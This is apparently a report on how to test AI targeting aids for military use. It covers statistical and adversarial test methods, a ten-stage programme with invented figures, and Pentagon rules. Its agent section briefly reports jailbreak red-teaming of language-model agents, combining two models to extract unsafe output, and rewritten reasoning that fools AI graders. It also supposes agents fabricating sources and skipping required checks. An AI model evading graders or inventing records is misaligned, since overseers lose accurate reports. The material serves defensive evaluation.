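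The saving grows with the number of conditions. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) lists 15 tests as the minimum to cover every pair of 13 three-level conditions, and 45 tests for every triple of 14. Removing conditions from a covering array leaves the remaining ones covered, so eight conditions need at most 15 tests for all pairs and at most 45 for all triples. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) reports that 15 tests are enough for all pairs of up to 20 three-level conditions, which have about 3.5 billion possible cases. Testers do not have to construct covering arrays themselves, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology keeps an online database of them (*Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields*, 2017).

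Eight conditions with three levels each produce 1,512 different combinations of three settings. Each test contains 56 of them, so 15 tests can cover at most 840, or 56 percent. Hiess and Kampel cite analyses of failure reports in which most software failures involved at most four to six conditions. A rule in their paper implies that covering every combination of four settings among these eight conditions takes at least 99 tests. Those failure reports describe conventional software, so the same limit may not apply to a learned recogniser, which combines the values of thousands of pixels.

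One test per combination also doesn't measure a failure rate. Conventional software that fails on a certain pair of settings will often fail every time, so a single run can be enough. But a recogniser might fail on 10 percent of hazy pictures taken at dusk, and a test with one picture would then miss the problem nine times out of ten. Testers can use many pictures for each row of the table. Using 299 pictures for each of 45 rows would take 13,455 pictures, a large but feasible number. However, the covering array would still leave out any condition the testers didn't include, such as the water tanker missing from the training data.

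### Fuzz testing and differential testing

Fuzz testing needs less foresight because a program generates the unusual inputs. The program starts with valid inputs, changes them at random, runs the software on them and records any crash. More advanced versions keep the inputs that make the software run code that earlier inputs did not reach, and change those again. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1990) fed random characters to almost 90 standard programs and crashed about a quarter of them.

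Fuzz testing suits the parts of a targeting aid that handle data. A tester could send the fusion software messages with missing times or impossible coordinates, or repeat the same frame for a minute. A recogniser is harder to test this way because a wrong label doesn't cause a crash, so the testing program needs some other way to detect a mistake.

One way to search for rare failures is to change a picture in ways that should not affect the result. Seif and colleagues describe one such method, DeepTest, which changes a picture's brightness and contrast and shifts, scales or rotates it. If a recogniser labels a picture "launcher" and a slightly darker copy "lorry", at least one answer is wrong, and no one has to label the copy by hand. Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018), who developed DeepTest, used it on three models that steer self-driving cars and found thousands of errors. The method finds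 only failures that occur in close variants of existing pictures, made with changes someone has programmed. It also misses an error if the recogniser gives both pictures the same wrong label.

In differential testing, testers give the same input to two or more systems that are supposed to do the same job and investigate wherever the answers differ. DeepXplore, by Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), adds a search that changes a picture step by step to make one model disagree with the others and to activate parts of the network that earlier tests left inactive. On a laptop, it found an input that exposed wrong behaviour about once a second on average, across 15 models and five data sets.

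The main weakness of differential testing is that models can share a mistake. If three recognisers learned from the same desert footage, all three may label a water tanker "launcher", and comparing them will not reveal the error. The method should therefore work better when the models come from different developers and were trained on different data, although an army may not have several such models to compare. It is also useful for checking an update, since the old version is always available. Analysts can look at the pictures on which the old and new versions disagree to see where the update has changed something.

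### Searching a simulator for failures

The methods described so far mostly test one input at a time, but many of the failures described earlier develop over several minutes. For example, the video feed freezes while software is tracking a truck, the truck turns, another truck passes, and the software follows the wrong one. A simulator can run thousands of such sequences, but if it picks events at random, very few of the sequences will produce a failure.

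Adaptive stress testing steers the simulator towards trouble. At each step, a search program chooses the disturbances, such as a lost frame, a gust of wind or a turn by the truck. When the run ends, the program receives a score that is higher if the system failed or came close to failing, and higher if the disturbances were likely ones. It uses the scores to choose better disturbances in the next run. In effect, it looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that ends in failure:

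$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to the system failing}$$

A search for failures is more useful when it includes the probability of each sequence of events, because absurd sequences can easily make a system fail, and engineers learn little from them.

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied the method to software that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18. They found none in the other 82, but a longer search or a different algorithm might have.

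The search deliberately picked unlucky combinations of events, so the 18 percent measures how often the search succeeded, not how often the avoidance software would fail across all encounters. A better search would have raised the figure without any change to the software. The same applies to every method that looks for failures. If a program tries 10,000 altered pictures and finds 200 that fool the launcher model, this shows that the weakness exists, but the 2 percent doesn't measure how often such pictures will occur over a real battlefield. The failures may all be variations on one very unlikely scene.

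Finding a failure is useful even if its frequency is unknown, because engineers can fix it or restrict the system's use. But a commander deciding whether the aid is good enough will also want to know how often it fails.

### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

Importance sampling can supply that rate if the testers know how common each situation is in use. They test rare, difficult situations more often than these occur in reality and then give each result a smaller weight to compensate. If $p(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in use and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

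$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the system fails in trial $i$ and 0 if it does not.

Suppose that one vehicle in 1,000 stands under camouflage netting, and that the model mislabels 10 percent of those vehicles and no others. Its true failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. In a random test of 1,000 vehicles, the testers would expect to see one under netting and would probably see no failure at all. If they instead make half of the 1,000 test vehicles netted ones, they should see about 50 failures. Each has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimate is

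$$\frac{50 \times 0.002}{1{,}000} = 0.0001$$

which is the correct rate. A random test would need about half a million vehicles to give an equally precise answer.

Real gains are usually smaller, because testers don't know beforehand exactly where the failures are. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used a version that learns where to sample as it runs. In simulated motorway driving, it was 2 to 20 times as fast as random sampling.

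The weights can also make the estimate unreliable. In the netting example, an ordinary vehicle has a weight of $0.999/0.5$, or about 2, which is 999 times the weight of a netted one. One unexpected failure on an ordinary vehicle would raise the estimate from 0.0001 to about 0.0021. If the testers had happened not to see that failure, they would have reported a rate that was far too low, with a misleadingly small margin of error. A situation that the test never includes adds nothing to the estimate, however often the system would fail in it.

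For a targeting aid, the most serious limit is that the enemy partly controls $p(x)$. If the enemy puts nets over one vehicle in ten instead of one in 1,000, the same 50 failures imply a failure rate of about 1 percent, a hundred times higher. As with smoke in the earlier example, testers can recalculate the rate for any amount of netting without repeating the trials, so they should give a commander estimates for several amounts.

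### How a simulator can hide the failure

Simulated tests can't reveal a failure whose cause is missing from the simulator. For example, a targeting aid might confuse two trucks when video frames arrive late, but the simulator delivers every frame on time. Even a million simulated flights would not trigger this fault, and the adaptive search would not find it either, because it can only choose among the disturbances that programmers built in.

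Learned models are harder to test in simulation because people can't be sure which details affect them. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI testing warns that such models may be sensitive to features of the data that seem irrelevant to a person, so a simulated scene can look convincing and still lack the detail that causes the error. For example, Rainey and colleagues' radar models, trained on simulated vehicles, at first recognised few real ones.

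The guidebook adds that a high-fidelity simulation should run the system's actual software, since a simplified stand-in may not fail in the same ways. The government can do this only if it has bought the rights to use the software. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, says that several systems have already become black boxes to their testers because the government lacked those rights. Without knowing how a system makes its decisions, testers have little basis for extending their results to scenarios they haven't tried.

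A search may also find a failure that exists only in the simulator, perhaps because the recogniser reacts to shadows that the software draws wrongly. Engineers could then spend weeks repairing a fault that would never occur in real use.

Testers compare a simulator with real trials to find out how far to trust it. A Defense Science Board study quoted in the guidebook recommends simulating thousands of cases and then running live tests of corner cases across the system's range. Restaging the failures found by a search is a good way to check whether they are real. Checking for failures that the simulator misses is much harder, because testers have to fly in conditions it rates as safe, and the zero-failure formula applies again. After twenty live flights without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 14 percent. The guidebook also cautions that agreement in tested conditions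 does not validate the simulator in untested ones, because the system's behaviour may change abruptly between them.

Building a simulator that decision-makers trust can be a large project. Schmidt and colleagues describe the Joint Simulation Environment, which the Pentagon built for the F-35 fighter, as both an essential achievement and a cautionary example. It lets pilots fight simulated battles that would be too dangerous or expensive on an open range, but its developers needed detailed planning and a clear understanding of the physics to make its results credible. Pilots finished the F-35's formal operational trials in the simulator in September 2023, years behind schedule. Developers who change a targeting aid every few weeks can't wait that long, yet Schmidt and colleagues warn that unvalidated simulators risk creating false confidence.

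### Red teams

A red team is a group of people who attack a system as an enemy would, to find out how it can fail. The organisers set a goal, such as hiding a launcher or making the system propose a clinic as a target, and state how much time and access the team will have. The team studies the system, tries an attack and uses what it learns to design the next one. It can use any of the tricks described earlier, from decoys to forged records, and combine them in ways that no one has programmed into a simulator. The organisers should record failed attacks as well as successful ones, and a team should try again after the developers have made repairs.

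*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a public exercise of this kind in which participants sent about 1.8 million attacks to 22 language-model agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 of the attacks, or about 3 percent, made an agent break its rules. Most of the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts. An enemy who can keep trying needs only one success, so the number of attempts before the first success is more useful to a buyer than the share of attempts that succeed.

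A red team's failure to break a system is the hardest result to interpret, because the system may be strong or the team may have been weak, short of time or unlucky. Kaur shows that the strength of this evidence for safety depends on how well the team's results distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. If a team breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones, its failure to break a system multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. If a second team also breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems but breaks 85 percent of safe ones, one failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and even five independent failures multiply them by less than eight.

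Kaur made these percentages up as an illustration, and real teams seldom know theirs. Organisers could estimate a team's percentages by giving it some systems with known weaknesses and some that have resisted every earlier attack, without revealing which is which. If the team misses the known weaknesses, its failure to find any in the real system is little evidence that there are none.

Porter and colleagues suggest also measuring how quickly the red team finds new ways to exploit the system and how quickly the developers counter them. If the team finds a new weakness every two weeks and each repair takes six weeks, the system will have about three known, unrepaired weaknesses at any time. These measurements describe a long war better than a single pass or fail does, but they reflect the developers' organisation as much as the software, and they are only as realistic as the red team's imitation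 of the enemy.

### Formal proof

All of these methods try a finite number of cases, whereas formal proof covers every case in a defined set. Testers first state a property, such as "the score for 'launcher' stays above the score for 'lorry' for every picture within this range of brightness". A program then calculates the range of values that each layer of the network could produce. If the property holds even for the worst values in the final range, the program has proved it.

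In a very simple model, the lead of "launcher" over "lorry" might be $2a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are two measurements from the picture. If $a$ lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, the smallest possible lead is

$$2 \times 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.9$$

so "launcher" wins for every picture in the range. No amount of ordinary testing could establish this, because there are infinitely many values of $a$ and $b$.

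Because a real network has many layers, the calculated ranges tend to become too wide. For example, even if two intermediate values always rise together, a simple calculation may pair the highest value of one with the lowest value of the other and report a failure that could never happen. The program can divide the original range into smaller pieces and try again, but there may be too many pieces for any computer to check. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, a tool called Neurify verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, its simple computing units. A network that size is large enough for some safety-critical uses, but the guidebook notes that it is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model.

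Rounding can also undermine a proof, because most formal methods assume exact numbers and computers don't store them exactly. Many learned models use relatively low precision, according to the guidebook. A proof about the original launcher model would therefore not automatically hold for a compressed version on a drone.

The hardest part of a proof is stating the right property to prove. Testers can define a range of brightness in numbers, but nobody has a mathematical definition of everything that looks like a launcher. So a proof, like the guarantees against small attacks described earlier, can't show that the model will recognise launchers in general.

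Formal proof may be more useful for the conventional software around the model, where engineers can state exactly what should happen. For instance, they might prove that the fusion software never replaces the time of an observation with the time the record arrived. The proof would cover every possible message, including those no tester thought to send, but it would not show that the sensor had recorded the correct time.

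## What testing should cover before a targeting aid is fielded

Before testers search for failures, someone has to decide which failures matter and how many of them users could accept. A test programme covers such questions in order because each stage depends on earlier ones. For instance, testers can't say whether a smoky picture is a fair test without an agreed operating envelope.

The ten-stage programme in the table draws on official American guidance and on the failures described earlier, but it is not an official standard. The worked example and all its figures are invented. The example is a targeting aid that uses the launcher model from earlier examples to look for missile launchers in drone video, checks the target database for a record of each place, and sends its proposals, called nominations, to an analyst.

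| Stage | What goes in | What evidence comes out | What would stop fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the task and operating envelope | Commanders' needs; expected places, weather, sensors and enemy behaviour | A written task, an envelope and a list of likely misuses | A statement too vague to test |
| 2. Analyse hazards | The task, past accidents, advice from operators and lawyers | A list of possible harms, each linked to a test or safeguard | A serious hazard with neither |
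| 3. Audit the data | Training and test pictures, target records, notes on their origin | Counts of gaps, wrong labels, overlaps and outdated records | Data that nobody can trace, or test pictures that overlap with the training set |
| 4. Test the model | The exact version that will fly, an independent test set | Average and worst-case error rates for each condition | A dangerous error above its limit, whatever the average |
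| 5. Test the whole system | Model, fusion software, databases, clocks and network | Errors in position, matching and timing | A correction that disappears without a warning |
| 6. Test it with operators | Ordinary analysts at a wartime pace, planted errors | Errors caught, time taken, a comparison with unaided analysts | More dangerous errors with the aid than without it |
| 7. Test it under spoofing and lost feeds | Decoys, false positions, delays and cuts | Results for each combination | Too many false nominations that nobody corrects |
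| 8. State limits on use | All earlier results | Rules that operators or software can check | A limit that nobody can enforce |
| 9. Decide | The assurance case | A signed decision with an owner and an expiry date | A main claim that rests on an untested assumption |
| 10. Monitor and retest | Field records, updates, incidents | Trends, rechecked samples, new test results | A major change without a retest, which would suspend use |

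Kapusta and colleagues propose an assurance framework with similar stages and expect developers to repeat some stages many times. If an operator trial reveals a hazard that nobody had listed, the team returns to the second stage.

### The task, the hazards and the data

The launcher model's envelope, described earlier, covers daylight video over open desert, but the whole aid also needs limits on how out of date its data can be. A launcher moving at 15 metres a second travels 150 metres in 10 seconds, so the aid's envelope might allow video up to 10 seconds old for moving targets. It might also require database records to have been checked within the past 90 days.

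Kapusta and colleagues include foreseeable misuse in the description of a system's scope. A unit short of analysts may leave the aid running at dusk or treat its nominations as confirmed targets. Testers should find out what happens in both cases, even though the rules forbid them.

The task statement also affects what developers try to achieve. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI testing describes a hypothetical chemical-weapon detector whose contract rewards only a high detection rate. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. A contract that paid only for the launcher aid's recall could lead to the same result.

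A team can find hazards, the conditions that can lead to harm, by starting from a harm and working backwards. A strike on a water tanker, for example, might require a wrong label, an old record that describes the place as a launch site, and an analyst with only 30 seconds to check. The test pictures should therefore include tankers, the system test should include outdated records, and the operator test should include time pressure. The team can also work forwards from each component, for example by asking what the aid would do if the database stopped responding. Neither method will reveal a harm that nobody on the team can imagine, so red teams and automated searches are necessary later.

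The data audit has two parts, which the Department of Defense's guidebook calls verification and validation. Verification establishes that the data are correct, properly labelled, sufficient and free from poisoning, and validation establishes that they suit the mission. Developers can help by supplying a data card, a short document that records where the data came from, when and why they were collected, how the developers processed them and what limitations they have.

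Suppose the launcher aid's data card shows 20,000 training pictures from 40 flights. The auditors find that six of those flights supplied 15,000 of the training pictures and 300 of the 2,000 pictures in the independent test set, so they remove the 300 from the test set. They also find that only 12 training pictures show a water tanker, so the developers need to collect more.

The target database also needs an audit, because the aid will use it in the field. Some records may describe sites whose use has since changed, as the record behind the Minab strike did. If auditors compared 200 randomly chosen records with recent satellite pictures and found 14 that were outdated in this way, or 7 percent, that would suggest about 350 such records in a database of 5,000.

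### The model and the whole system

The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends measuring a model's average and worst-case performance separately, often by different methods. Testers traditionally measure performance under selected conditions and estimate it between them, assuming that it changes smoothly. This works for most aircraft, and physics predicts the main exceptions, such as sudden changes near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a learned model will fail. Its failures can be scattered through the middle of its operating range, under ordinary conditions.

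Suppose the launcher model's recall is 92 percent at 2,000 metres and 90 percent at 4,000. A tester would expect about 91 percent at 3,000, but an automated search might find a combination of sun angle and camera angle at that distance for which recall is 55 percent. A commander who saw only the first two figures would be badly misinformed, even though both are correct.

Test results describe a model with one set of parameters. According to the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, training on the same data several times can produce different models. The manual also requires testers to consider the effects of compressing a model for other hardware. Testers should therefore repeat the tests whenever the developers compress or retrain the model.

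In the next stage, testers connect the model to the fusion software, the databases and the network. To check for lost corrections like the one in the Minab case, they enter 50 corrections across all the tools analysts use. Forty-seven reach the aid within five minutes, but three never do because one tool stores coordinates in a different format. The aid shows no sign that anything is missing, so fielding stops until engineers fix the fault.

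Separate teams can each approve their own part of a system and still miss a danger that arises from how the parts interact. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for familiar software flaws without trying altered inputs, and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanics without considering how such inputs might make it move. For the launcher aid, one team might confirm that the network is secure and another that the model is accurate, with neither checking what happens when a launcher is labelled correctly but its reported position is false.

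Developers can also add runtime assurance, in which a decision module monitors the model and switches to a simpler, more dependable alternative when the model appears unreliable. In the launcher aid, the alternative could be an analyst watching the raw video. Under the Department of Defense's guidebook, testers must then verify that the module detects unreliable output in real time, that the switch happens quickly enough, that the alternative can do the job, and that the parts do not interact in harmful ways. If the alternative is a person, testers must also examine attention, fatigue and response time. For an image recogniser, detecting unreliable output may be the hardest requirement to meet, because detectors of unfamiliar inputs often fail to flag images that the model has mislabelled.

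### Analysts and the aid together

An operator test should compare analysts' decisions with and without the aid, because an accurate aid can still make those decisions worse. In the example, 24 ordinary analysts work through the same number of scenes with the aid as without it. The aid makes 400 nominations, and the testers know that 40 are false.

With two minutes for each nomination, the analysts reject 30 of the false ones and pass on 10. With 30 seconds, they reject 16 and pass on 24. Analysts without the aid put forward 12 false targets and find fewer real launchers. The aid therefore improves on unaided work at two minutes per nomination but doubles the number of false targets at 30 seconds. The programme should set a limit that units can apply, of no more than 30 nominations an hour for each analyst.

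The trial probably makes the analysts look more careful than they will be in the field. They know someone is watching and may suspect planted errors. Also, one nomination in ten in the trial is false, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Testers could run part of the trial with a false nomination rate of 1 percent, but they would need about ten times as many nominations to see the same number of errors.

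The Department of Defense's manual also requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and respond to it, and whether they can predict what the system will do when it leaves its expected performance envelope. For the launcher aid, testers could send the drone from open desert to the edge of a town without telling the analysts, then record how long the analysts keep approving nominations as before.

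### A test matrix for spoofing and lost feeds

Three conditions, three kinds of deception and three feed states make 27 combinations. The nine tests below, chosen with the covering-array method described earlier, cover every pair of settings. Each test consists of 100 ten-minute runs, with one real launcher in each run. "New sensor" means a camera whose images were not in the training data. A late feed runs 60 seconds behind, and a lost feed stops partway through the run.

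A nomination is false if the object is not a launcher, or if the aid places a launcher more than 50 metres from its true position. The last column gives the median time for the runs in which the aid detected a feed fault. All figures are invented.

| Test | Condition | Deception | Feed | False nominations | Corrected by analysts | Launchers missed | Runs with a warning | Time to notice feed fault |
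|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | None | Live | 4 | 3 | 9 | 2 | – |
| 2 | Clear | Decoy | Late | 38 | 12 | 14 | 71 | 14 s |
| 3 | Clear | False position | Lost | 29 | 24 | 74 | 100 | 3 s |
| 4 | Smoke | None | Late | 17 | 11 | 48 | 88 | 15 s |
| 5 | Smoke | Decoy | Lost | 24 | 17 | 81 | 100 | 3 s |
| 6 | Smoke | False position | Live | 61 | 9 | 44 | 64 | – |
| 7 | New sensor | None | Lost | 12 | 9 | 66 | 100 | 4 s |
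| 8 | New sensor | Decoy | Live | 47 | 14 | 35 | 35 | – |
| 9 | New sensor | False position | Late | 66 | 13 | 39 | 74 | 41 s |

If the programme decided beforehand to accept at most ten uncorrected false nominations in any test, tests 2, 6, 8 and 9 would exceed the limit, with 26, 52, 33 and 53 respectively.

The aid passed all three tests with a lost feed. It detected the loss within seconds, warned the analysts every time and stopped making nominations. As a result, it missed between 66 and 81 of the 100 launchers. A table without the column for missed launchers would favour an aid that never nominates anything.

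In test 6, the aid gave a warning in 64 runs, but every warning was about the smoke. The analysts looked more closely at the object, confirmed that it was a launcher and approved it, although its coordinates were wrong. Testers therefore need to record what each warning is about as well as the number of warnings. In test 9, the aid took 41 seconds to detect the delay, perhaps because the new camera records the time differently. A launcher travelling at 15 metres a second would move 615 metres in that time.

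The matrix alone cannot show what caused an error, because several conditions change from one row to the next. To find out whether smoke contributed to the errors in test 6, testers would have to repeat the test in clear air. The matrix also omits 18 of the 27 combinations, including smoke with a decoy and a late feed.

The 900 runs take 150 hours, so much of this work would use recorded or simulated video. The Department of Defense's manual also calls for combining live systems with simulation to explore failures and degraded states safely.

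### Limits on use and the decision to field

The programme can drop tests 8 and 9 if it bans the new camera until developers have trained the model on it. It can't exclude the decoy in test 2 or the false position in test 6 this way, because the enemy decides when to use them, and banning the aid wherever the enemy might use deception would rule it out for most of a war.

Suppose engineers try to repair those two failures by making the aid check the drone's satellite position against its inertial sensors and requiring a heat reading before it nominates a parked launcher. When testers repeat tests 2 and 6, the uncorrected false nominations fall to eight and six. When they repeat test 1, missed launchers rise from 9 to 15 because some launchers have been standing cold. The person who decides whether to field the aid should see both changes.

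Limits are more dependable when software enforces them than when they are only written in a handbook, particularly for analysts working under pressure. The software can block the aid from starting with an unapproved camera and stop it from nominating moving targets when the video is more than 10 seconds old. The limit of 30 nominations an hour could be a software setting, with a record of who changed it and when.

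The results then go into an assurance case, a structured argument that links test evidence to a claim that the system is fit for a stated use. For the launcher aid, the main claim might be that, within the stated limits, analysts who use it put forward fewer false targets and miss fewer launchers than analysts who do not. The case must also include reasons to expect results from a test range to hold in a war.

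That argument is often the weakest part. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that claims and evidence without a sound argument create only the appearance of assurance. Suppose the aid passes every repeated test, but the testers' workshop built the decoys in a week and the enemy has been improving its own for a year. The evidence is accurate but gives little reason to expect the same results against the enemy.

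Kapusta and colleagues recommend agreeing at the start of the programme on how reviewers will examine and accept the case. If managers set the limits only after seeing the results, they will be tempted to choose ones that the aid already meets. Someone outside the test organisation usually decides whether to field the aid, and also has to weigh military need, cost and time.

A reasonable objection to fixed stopping rules is that analysts without the aid also make mistakes, and in a war a launcher they miss may kill people while engineers repair a minor fault. The comparison with unaided analysts partly answers this by showing whether waiting is safer. A commander can also accept the aid for a narrower task, or waive a limit in an emergency. A waiver should name the person who accepts the risk, state the reason and expire on a fixed date, so that it does not become routine.

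### Monitoring and retesting

Different changes require different tests. A new camera requires the model tests and the matrix rows for a new sensor. A new database feed requires the correction test, and a retrained model requires every stage from the fourth onwards. Kapusta and colleagues also call for reassessment at regular intervals and whenever someone identifies an unexpected risk, such as a new type of decoy.

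Other changes happen without any update. Suppose analysts normally reject 40 of the aid's 400 nominations a week. If each nomination has an independent 10 percent chance of rejection, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 6$$

so more than 58 rejections, three standard deviations above normal, would be a good reason to investigate. The enemy may have changed its camouflage, or the weather may have changed.

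A fall to 15 rejections also needs investigation, because the aid may have improved or the analysts may have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues make this point about approval rates, which rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. A second team could recheck a random sample of approved nominations to find out which has happened. The team should also examine some video in which the aid found nothing, because the rejection count does not include missed launchers.

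### How the Department of Defense's manual compares

The Department of Defense's manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024, contains many of these elements. The table compares five of its provisions with the programme for the launcher aid.

| What the manual requires | What the invented programme adds |
|---|---|
| An independent test set that the developers do not see, with out-of-distribution examples and room for erroneous inputs | An audit of the target records that the aid reads in use |
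| Tests of counter-AI techniques: data poisoning, evasion, and attempts to question the system or extract information from it | Separate tests of decoys and false positions, with analysts taking part |
| Exploration of failures and degraded states in combined live and simulated tests | Separate results for late and lost feeds, with the time the aid takes to notice |
| Evaluation of users' ability to recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour | A comparison with analysts who work without the aid |
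| Timely detection of data drift, a monitoring plan and criteria for further testing | Numerical triggers, and checks on whether analysts still review nominations |

The manual includes other safeguards. A trusted agent helps maintain the test data, and the independent set should grow over time. Test organisations must support monitoring in the field, including automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

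The manual does not set pass marks, which makes sense because it covers many kinds of system, and an acceptable error rate for a supply forecast may be intolerable for a targeting aid. But each programme's requirements must then set the numbers, and a programme under pressure to deliver has a reason to choose easy ones. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can also approve exceptions for major programmes.

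The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Yet its instructions for test plans list hallucinations among the things that could take a system outside its expected limits, and its glossary defines the term. It gives testers no procedure for measuring hallucinations in a language model. These provisions come from the December 2024 text, and any later changes would appear on the department's directives website.

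### Which targeting aids DoD Directive 3000.09 reaches

DoD Directive 3000.09, mentioned earlier, covers autonomy in weapons. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive also counts as semi-autonomous weapon systems that identify or prioritise possible targets, provided an operator still selects the ones to engage.

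The launcher model could therefore fall into different categories depending on where an army installs it:

| Use of the launcher model | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Separate software that sends nominations to analysts, who may later assign a weapon | Not itself a weapon system, so the directive does not clearly apply |
| Part of a missile system that shows possible targets to an operator, who selects one | Semi-autonomous weapon: the testing rules apply |
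| Part of a flying munition that chooses a launcher after take-off | Autonomous weapon: the testing rules and senior reviews apply |

The testing rules require realistic developmental and operational tests, and retesting when software changes create new operating states. The service that owns the weapon must monitor it for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing.

Senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI testing, they check in the first review that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets, and that the test plans cover realistic conditions, including enemy action. The second review includes a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

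A separate targeting aid like Maven would normally be in the first row of the table. Such aids are treated differently because a person stands between their proposals and any attack. However, the categories depend on the system's design, not on how carefully people check its output. An aid that sends an analyst hundreds of nominations a day could influence far more strikes than a single munition that has passed two senior reviews. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends the directive's principles for all autonomous systems, including those that are not weapons, but it excludes most targeting aids from its own scope. The manual on operational testing is therefore more relevant to them.

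### What language-model agents change

Suppose the army adds a language-model agent to the launcher aid to answer questions such as which launchers could reach a base tonight. Richard and colleagues examined whether established tests would work for such agents. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 American, British and NATO documents and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

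They then derived ten narrower claims that evidence might support. The table groups the assumptions and claims into the review's four clusters.

| What established tests assume | How agents weaken the assumption | Narrower claims |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can describe the behaviour, the inputs and the connected systems in advance | An agent chooses its own steps and sources, and may gain new tools | The agent is fit for one stated role. Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks right. Software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before they take effect |
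| Repeated trials are comparable, old results stay valid and the goal stays the same | Small differences grow from step to step, memory builds up and priorities shift | Testers can distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. They can trace its cause. Corrections reach everything that depends on them in time |
| Parts that work separately also work together | Agents send one another free text that nobody specified in advance | Testers measure the assembled system again. They can observe the messages inside it. They can trace failures to their origin. They can detect unexpected group behaviour |
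| An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | The agent is opaque, changes over time and can work faster than people can check | None assessed |

In the launcher example, the agent might give the right list of launchers without checking the no-strike list. A test of the whole sequence of steps would catch this omission, but a test of only the final answer would not. Ordinary software could also block any nomination that lacks a record of the no-strike check. Testers can confirm that the block works without predicting everything else the agent might do.

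Testers should also measure how much the agent's answers vary when the question and data stay the same. Suppose they ask a question 50 times. In 41 runs the agent lists the same six launchers, in six it leaves one out, and in three it adds a launcher that appears in no source. A tester who asked only once would have an 82 percent chance of getting the usual answer and seeing neither error. Requiring a link to a source record for every launcher would catch the invented ones if the software checked that the record exists.

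An agent that keeps notes between shifts can change its behaviour while its version number stays the same, so the change would not trigger a rule that requires new tests after each software update. Richard and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed its tests, give the frozen copy and the agent in use a sample of the same live inputs, and compare the results. Testers could also withdraw a false track and measure how long it takes to disappear from every summary that relied on it.

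Testing agents one at a time is not enough either. The review cites an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models, although each model alone complied less than 3 percent of the time. The attacker paired the models deliberately, and the experiment did not involve a military system, but it shows that testing models separately can miss risks that arise when they are combined.

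Using another language model to grade the agent would make large tests cheaper, but the agent's stated reasoning can mislead the grader. Research cited in the review found that rewriting this reasoning, while leaving the agent's actions unchanged, could raise graders' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. Graders are therefore better suited to selecting runs for people to examine than to certifying an agent.

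Richard and colleagues inferred most of their review's findings from how agents work and from published test methods. They did not test any agents, and classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. The ten claims are therefore a plan for collecting evidence, and an army would still have to show that each one holds for its own agent.

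Human supervision remains the largest gap. Richard and colleagues left it out of their assessment of remedies because studying it requires experiments with operators and a stable measure of the system's performance. A limit of 30 nominations an hour could be set from the launcher aid's trial because the aid's error rate stayed constant during the trial. If an agent's memory changes its error rate the following month, that limit may no longer give analysts enough time to catch its mistakes.

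## How much of this testing is done in practice

Armed forces keep most detailed test results secret, so outsiders can seldom compare a fielded targeting aid with the ten-stage programme. The best public evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2026 it published one report on the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing and another, which included a survey about ten projects, on how the Pentagon applies its own AI guidelines. Both deal mainly with staff, rules and procedures, so they are good evidence of how much independent checking is likely but contain no error rates for targeting aids.

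### Ways to reach users with less testing

The tests that military equipment must undergo depend partly on how the Pentagon buys it. US law requires operational testing of major weapon programmes before full production. The middle tier of acquisition, which Congress created in 2015, is a faster route that skips many of the usual steps. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), this route lies outside the formal mandate of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, although the director's office can put such programmes on its oversight list. In February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them.

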